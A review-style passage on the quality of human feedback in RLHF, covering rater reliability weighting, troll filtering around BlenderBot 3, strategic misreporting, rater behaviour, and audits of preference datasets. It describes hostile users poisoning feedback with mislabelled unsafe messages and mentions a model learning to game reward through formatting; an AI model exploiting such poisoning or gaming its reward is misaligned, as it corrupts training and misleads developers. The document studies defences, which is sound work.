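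Asking about uncertain cases can backfire if the software trusts every answer equally. For the bachelor's thesis *The Human Factor*, Páez Franco (2024) reversed a share of simulated comparisons at random. Reversing 25% significantly lowered scores in the two harder tasks of three. In one of them, a simulated moon landing, increasing the share of reversals hurt agents that asked about uncertain cases more than those that asked about randomly chosen ones. The thesis describes the reversals as diversity, but random reversals are closer to error. Each result also averages only three runs.

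### Reliability from agreement alone

Agents trained only on comparisons have no ordinary reward to start from, but the raters' agreement with one another still contains information. If two raters make independent errors, and are equally likely to err whichever clip is better, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

$$c_{ij}=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

In the example with three trainers, the best one agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, so $c_{12}=c_{13}=0.16$. The other two agree with each other 52% of the time, so $c_{23}=0.04$. The developer can then work out the first trainer's reliability without knowing a single right answer:

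$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=0.64$$

This gives $p_1=0.9$ or $p_1=0.1$. Trainers who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would agree with one another as often as trainers who were right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, so the developer has to assume that the crowd is mostly right.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a version of this idea to larger crowds, using the spectral meta-learner of Parisi and colleagues (2014). This method builds a table of how the raters' answers vary together and takes each rater's weight from the main pattern in the table (its leading eigenvector). In theory the weights are roughly proportional to $2p-1$, which is close to the logarithmic rule for raters who are only slightly better than chance.

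Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom erred on 15% to 40% of comparisons, about the range an earlier study found in people. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. They were also more accurate than the best single rater in nearly all crowds. The advantage over majority vote was larger when raters' skills varied more.

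The researchers then trained three simulated robots using labels from a crowd of 15 raters, for which they expected weighting to improve accuracy by about four points. The robots behaved better with weighted labels than with majority vote on all three tasks, and on two of them they did nearly as well as with perfect labels. Better labels in an early round may improve the clips and rewards in later rounds, which would explain why a small gain in accuracy mattered. The difference was smaller with a second crowd, for which the researchers expected little gain. The results leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs. The method also requires every rater to answer every question, which would be expensive with real people.

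### When a low weight silences a minority

A method that learns reliability from agreement treats any lasting disagreement with the crowd as error. Suppose the ten annotators who split six to four between a secular and a religious reply to a grieving user each follow their own taste 80% of the time. If the software estimates their reliability from questions about religion, it will rate the six as 80% reliable and the four as only 20% reliable, with weights of 1.4 and −1.4. If all ten then vote according to taste, the four votes for the religious reply count as evidence for the secular one. The six-to-four split becomes odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, that the secular reply is "correct".

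The effect is milder if religion comes up in only a tenth of the questions and the two groups agree on the rest. The four then look 74% reliable and keep a weight of about 1.0. On religious questions, the majority's share of the vote still rises from 60% to about two thirds. The developer could avoid this by both measuring reliability and using the weights only on questions with a clear right answer.

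In Chhan and colleagues' test with a simulated hopping robot, the weights of a minority of raters dropped. Eleven of the 15 raters preferred clips of the robot moving forward quickly, and the other four preferred clips of it jumping high. After 25,000 training steps, a threshold of about zero separated the two groups' weights, so the crowd's label followed the majority. After 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both, the raters mostly agreed, and the weights no longer revealed two groups. Whether the weights reveal a minority therefore depends on what the current policy does.

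The weights can also help a minority if the developer looks for clusters in them before combining the labels. With 110 raters in one group and 40 in the other, a clustering program found both groups at that stage. Labels estimated separately for each group then matched that group's true preferences almost perfectly, with an error of about 1% for the minority.

### Helpers and trolls around BlenderBot 3

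Meta faced real hostile users when it opened a chatbot to adults in the United States in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which had 175 billion parameters and would keep learning from the public's conversations and feedback. The researchers knew the risk from Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had deliberately taught to behave badly in 2016. Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches instead of updating it during conversations, which gave its developers a chance to filter the data first.

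A companion paper by Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested such filters. The task was to tell safe messages from unsafe ones after training on 200 labelled messages from about 20 users. Crowdworkers had written the messages, but the researchers simulated the users' behaviour. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so 40% of all labels were wrong.

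To find suspicious labels, the software repeatedly trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels on the rest. It could then discard the messages on which the two disagreed, every message from users who disagreed too often, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages.

| What the filter removed | All users are helpers | Half are trolls |
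|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 5% | 12% |
| Exactly the wrong labels (an ideal case) | 4% | 8% |

A single odd label may be an honest mistake, but a user with many of them is probably a troll. Removing users alone worked less well, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The best filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not trolling. These mistaken removals did little harm here because bad labels were so common. When all the users were helpers, every removal was a mistake and the error rate rose slightly.

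In the real deployment, crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. Ju and colleagues then tested troll detection on 527 messages from 81 conversations. Scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified trolls more accurately than scoring it alone. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test measured how well the methods recognised bad messages, not dishonest ratings. The evidence that the filter protects training from hostile labels comes from the simulation.

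### Why an honest rater might exaggerate

A rater who cares about the system and pays close attention can also distort the result by exaggerating. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward model to each of three people and averages the models. Ana and Ben each value a joke in a reply at +1, and Chloe values it at −1.5. The average is +0.17, so the system tells jokes. If Chloe rated replies as though she valued a joke at −3, the average would be −0.33 and the system would stop telling jokes.

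Chloe can do this without choosing a reply she likes less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a value of −1.5 picks the version without a joke 82% of the time when the replies are otherwise equal. If she picks it 95% of the time, the software infers a value of −3. Ana and Ben have the same incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, and if they do, the ratings no longer measure how strongly anyone feels.

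A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that methods that maximise average welfare are not strategyproof, and neither is the max-min rule, which protects whoever is worst off. In their max-min example, two raters each get 0.5 from the selected reply. If the first pretends to dislike a quality she is indifferent to, the rule selects another reply, which gives her 0.75 and the other rater 0.375. When a method maximises average welfare, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, reduce that average almost to zero.

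### What strategyproof methods cost

Taking the median instead of the average removes Chloe's incentive to exaggerate. The median of +1, +1 and −1.5 is +1, and it stays there if she reports −3 or −100. But the median also fails to reflect real strength of feeling. If jokes really make Chloe 6 points worse off, they leave the group 4 points worse off in total, yet the median is still +1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable without further assumptions. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, which is 10% for ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or ignore all but two of the options. A rule that uses chance can only be a random mixture of such rules.

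Their own method assumes that a policy can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, such as humour without length. It fits a reward model to each rater separately and takes the median for each feature. Because the models are uncertain, it considers all the medians that fit the data and selects the policy with the best worst-case result. The uncertainty leaves a small incentive to misreport, and the bound on this incentive halves when each rater gives four times as many comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the loss of average welfare is at most

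$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa$ is larger when the comparisons tell the developer less about the best policy. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must give four times as many comparisons just to keep the second term the same. Half the annotators in Community Alignment gave 67 comparisons or fewer, which is very little for fitting a detailed model of one person.

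The first term also depends on the crowd's median preference approaching its average as the crowd grows. This assumption is reasonable when tastes are spread evenly around the middle. It fails when a third of people lose 6 points, as Chloe does, because the median stays at +1 and the average at −1.33 however many people take part. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on real ratings.

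Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine preferences that people have already reported, leaving aside the problem of estimating them. One strategyproof option is to hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face. People gain nothing by exaggerating, because the software counts only which option each person prefers. Another is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. In the example, voting always produces jokes, while random dictatorship produces them two thirds of the time. Random dictatorship gives Chloe her way in proportion to her share of the group, but neither method takes account of how much she minds the jokes.

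These results show that raters can have an incentive to exaggerate, but not that they do. A paid contractor who will never use the product probably has little reason to exaggerate. Regular users who know their ratings shape the next version have more reason, as do organised groups that want a system to favour their views.

### Planted feedback

People who plant feedback together do not make independent errors, so their agreement can look like reliability. According to Chhan and colleagues, Parisi's team proved that the spectral method can withstand a small group that tries to steer the result, and that its weights can expose the group. But in the hopping-robot test, the weights separated the honest minority in the same way. A developer cannot tell from the weights alone whether a cluster of dissenting raters is attacking the system or legitimately prefers something different, so someone has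 to look at what the group is asking for.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe research on training methods that tolerate a limited share of corrupted comparisons. These methods do not require a theory of why a rating is wrong, but their guarantees depend on the corrupted share staying below the assumed limit.

The most worrying result from the BlenderBot 3 research came when Ju and colleagues simulated trolls who supplied only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. Without filtering, the classifier's error rate was 21%. None of the filters lowered it, and the one that had worked best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28%. Removing exactly the bad labels would have reduced it to 5%. Ju and colleagues suspect the filters failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind. If so, a small set of such messages labelled by trusted people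 might help more than a better filter, though the researchers did not test this. They also suggest letting committed users police the feedback, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism.

Ju and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so they could not see whether repeated retraining would amplify or correct filtering mistakes. If a filter uses the current model's predictions to decide whom to trust, the first users to notice a new fault in the model will disagree with those predictions, and the filter may discard their ratings as trolling.

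## Making feedback open to inspection: effects on raters and developers

A rater can exaggerate strategically only if she knows that a system will learn from her answers. Telling raters how their feedback will be used may therefore change the feedback they give. Experiments with a bargaining game provide some evidence of this.

### Bargaining with an AI in training

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) gave online participants 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from a human partner. Participants received 5% of what they won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

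In their first experiment, Treiman and colleagues told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), by roughly 0.4 standard deviations judging from the reported test statistics. In a second experiment, the difference was about 0.6 for people who expected to meet the AI themselves and 0.7 for those who knew that only others would. They conclude that people will give up money to make an AI fair to others, though some participants may have expected others to return the favour.

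Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same change in behaviour across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When participants could play again later, knowing that their answers would not be used for training, those who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as a new habit. Giving feedback may therefore change a rater even if the system does nothing to influence her.

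In the 2023 experiments, participants training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so a feeling of being watched may explain part of the effect. The stakes were tiny, and the researchers did not explain how the AI would learn from participants' choices.

Raters who know they are training an AI may answer differently, and whether this spoils the data depends on what the developer wants to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI learns to split $10 with people in the way that earns it the most money. If people accept $3 offers 80% of the time and always accept $5, offering $3 earns the AI $5.60 on average, compared with $5 for the fair split. If people who know they are training it accept only 60% of $3 offers, the unfair offer earns $4.20 and the AI learns to offer $5. The trainers get the behaviour they wanted, but a developer who used their answers to predict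 everyday bargaining would make mistakes. In RLHF, developers usually want to know how a system should behave, so a deliberate answer may be better evidence than a spontaneous one. However, knowing that their responses train the system also helps people with worse aims, like the users who taught the chatbot Tay to be offensive.

### Teaching raters what the algorithm assumes

A developer can also explain how the algorithm will interpret a choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tested whether such an explanation makes people's choices fit the algorithm's assumptions better. Participants learned the scoring rules of a grid game in which a delivery vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes.

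The researchers tried to get participants to judge the routes either by the reward collected or by regret, which is how far a route falls short of the best decisions. Some participants saw the relevant number beside each route. Others learned to calculate it, using either the game they later judged or a different one. The smallest intervention changed only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

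The researchers then inferred a reward function from the choices and checked how often it led to nearly optimal behaviour under the true scoring rules.

| Intervention | Target | People in the group | Did choices fit the target better than in the control group? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Reward | 39 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
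| Training in the same game | Reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, they got worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training in another game | Reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training in another game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Reward | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as relatively small. The tests also compared individual answers, although in most experiments the many answers in each group came from only nine or ten people. The p-values therefore probably overstate how well the results would hold for other raters. Displaying the number works only as a demonstration, because calculating it requires the true reward.

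Data that fit the algorithm's assumption are not always more useful. Training people to judge by reward in the same game made their answers more predictable, but the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this decline to the ambiguity of comparisons based on reward. Teaching people to judge by regret had no measurable effect on their choices in a new game, perhaps because calculating regret tired them out. They reported more trouble focusing than people taught to judge by reward.

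A reworded question can also steer raters in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider how good the vehicle's position was after each route. Preferences shifted significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards the intended standard.

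Everyone in these experiments had learned the same scoring rules, which supports the researchers' claim that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. A developer collecting opinions about grief or politics has no known scoring rule to check against and could mistake a change in raters' values for clearer answers. In the test with a new game, the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted reward, so changing the algorithm's assumption may be safer than training people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. For example, winning a lottery brings more reward than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a mistake when judged by regret.

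### Finding readable patterns in ratings

The methods so far give raters more information. Developers and outsiders can also examine the ratings to find out what a model is likely to learn from them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that finds patterns without a researcher having to guess them first:

1. A program converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's.
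2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data with a few active features at a time, learns 32 features of these differences. On average, about four are active for any pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not match it.
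4. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to raters' choices.

For feature $j$, the regression is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more strongly reply A shows the feature than reply B does, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A positive $\beta_j$ means that raters tended to choose the reply with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

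The first three steps need no ratings, so a developer can check which differences the candidate responses contain before paying anyone to compare them. In PRISM, responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied responses, they differed more in topic and content. This supports using varied responses, and the method does not depend on the two scales of values used to design Community Alignment.

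Movva and colleagues applied the full method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For some of the patterns they found, the table shows how much a reply's chance of winning changes when the reply has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
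| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Some of these preferences conflict. For example, raters in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred an informal tone, while those in PRISM strongly disliked it. Developers often mix such datasets, and standard RLHF then fits a compromise without recording the conflict.

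The patterns are correlations, so each needs a closer look. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described their politics as centre or left. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who want environmental advice.

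The list of features is also incomplete, so an auditor who reads only the features will miss some of what a model can learn from the ratings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features predicted choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same ratings.

### From finding a fault to fixing it

After the audit of Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues tested whether relabelling helps. In the pairs of replies where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the relabelled data.

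Without the changes, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety part of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After 1,000 reversals it scored 46.2%, and its results on maths, instruction-following and other abilities did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the audit found a real fault and that correcting it improves a reward model. The researchers did not train a chat assistant against the repaired reward model, so the test does not show how much safer an assistant would become.

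Relabelling also replaces the users' judgment with the developer's. Few people would object to this when the request is for help with violence. But Chatbot Arena users also voted against replies that avoided sexual roleplay, and whether those votes are mistakes depends partly on what the service is for. If a developer publishes which votes it reversed and why, others can dispute those decisions.

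The same corrections also change Chatbot Arena's rankings, which companies cite as evidence of quality. With the relabelled votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The ranking depended heavily on how the researchers treated one kind of vote, even though no model's safety had changed.

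Readable features also let developers personalise a model to some preferences and not others. Community Alignment's annotators varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but a model that adapts only its formatting is unlikely to create a political echo chamber.

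### Principles and editable profiles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, summarise ratings as a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, and a program merges similar ones and keeps those that best predict the raters' choices. The aim is to find the list $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that maximises

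$$\text{agreement}\left(p_o,\,p_M(c)\right)$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the list.

The principles did not improve GPT-4o's agreement with ordinary human ratings, because it already shared most of the raters' preferences. To create a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles derived from just 65 examples. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. The principles therefore held information about the choices, but their effect depended on the model applying them. Different lists can also explain the same ratings about equally well, so a readable list is not proof of what the raters had in mind.

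Movva and colleagues compared their own method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI found broad principles, such as answering directly, but missed that people voted for unsafe replies in Chatbot Arena. The comparison is not independent, since Movva and colleagues developed one of the methods, but they also found that each method contributed information the other lacked.

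Neither method has raters check whether its conclusions are right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that lets people do this while they are still making choices. A language model lists reasons someone might choose either option, and a program condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each choice, the participant sees what the system has inferred about her and can change or remove it. For example, if she chose an emotional film only because of its leading actor, she can correct the inference that she loves emotional films.

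The system combines choices and corrections by minimising

$$-\sum_t\log P_\theta(\text{choice }t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's estimated preferences on each dimension, and $\bar{\theta}$ is the estimate implied by her corrections. The first term fits $\theta$ to her choices, the second discourages extreme estimates, and the third pulls $\theta$ towards $\bar{\theta}$, more strongly when $\mu$ is large.

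In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the readable dimensions predicted new choices better than randomly chosen ones did, and corrections could improve accuracy further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles, but the improved predictions matter more, since people might approve of a profile because it flatters them. These results concern predictions of individual choices. The method may be less effective for chatbots, since its dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among language-model replies, compared with roughly 14–17% in the other three domains.

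### When a stated reason is not the real one

Written reasons seem the most direct way to find out why someone preferred a reply. Movva and colleagues used annotators' explanations from part of the Community Alignment dataset to check the features their method had found. A language model compared 5,000 explanations with the features active in each pair of replies. About 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features chosen at random.

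The gap suggests that the features often capture what raters noticed. The remaining 40% may reflect features that the method missed, or explanations that were too brief or did not give the real reason. Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often cannot accurately describe what influenced their judgments. An annotator may sincerely praise a reply's accuracy when its confident tone persuaded her. A model trained on her explanation would learn the standard she believes she applied, which may be better or worse than the one she actually used.

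It may help to ask raters which features mattered to them as well as which option they prefer, as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes. If a person says she chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the system can infer that its weight probably did not matter. This gives the algorithm more to learn from, but the method still relies on her knowing her own reasons.

### Public input into the rules

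Developers can also let the public help write the standards that graders apply. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

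The project provides more direct evidence about trained systems than an audit can, because it compared finished models. It does not isolate the effect of openness, since the two constitutions differed in content and style as well as in who wrote them. Selecting statements with broad support also leaves out many of the questions people disagree on most.

For its collective-alignment work in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge responses to prompts about contested values. It then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The judgments mostly matched the rules. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the rules, adopting some and rejecting others. This gave the public some influence over the rules, but a revised rule changes a model's behaviour only if OpenAI applies it through training or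 instructions.

Published rules still leave room for interpretation. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo got very different results from the same principles, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Buyl and colleagues (2025) showing that human annotators also have considerable discretion in applying such principles. Outsiders would need to see examples of graded replies as well as the rules to check whether a developer follows them.

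### Privacy and gaming

Those examples can expose the people who supplied them. Movva and colleagues could identify the most divisive preferences only because Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, and they used demographic information to find differences by country, gender and politics. The same records could help someone identify an annotator. Removing names may not be enough if a written reason mentions a bereavement, an illness or a religious belief. Removing annotators' ID numbers as well would protect people better, but auditors could no longer tell a few people with firm views from many people who occasionally choose differently.

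Openness can also make a standard easier to exploit. Anyone who reads that headings, lists and bold type raise a reply's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 19 points can train a model to use them more, whether or not they help the reader. Hostile raters would benefit from knowing exactly how many suspicious labels lead a filter to remove a user. A developer could publish its standards for good replies and its audit results but show such thresholds only to an independent auditor. Secrecy would not prevent all gaming, however, because a model can learn during training that formatting earns a higher reward, even if nobody has published this.
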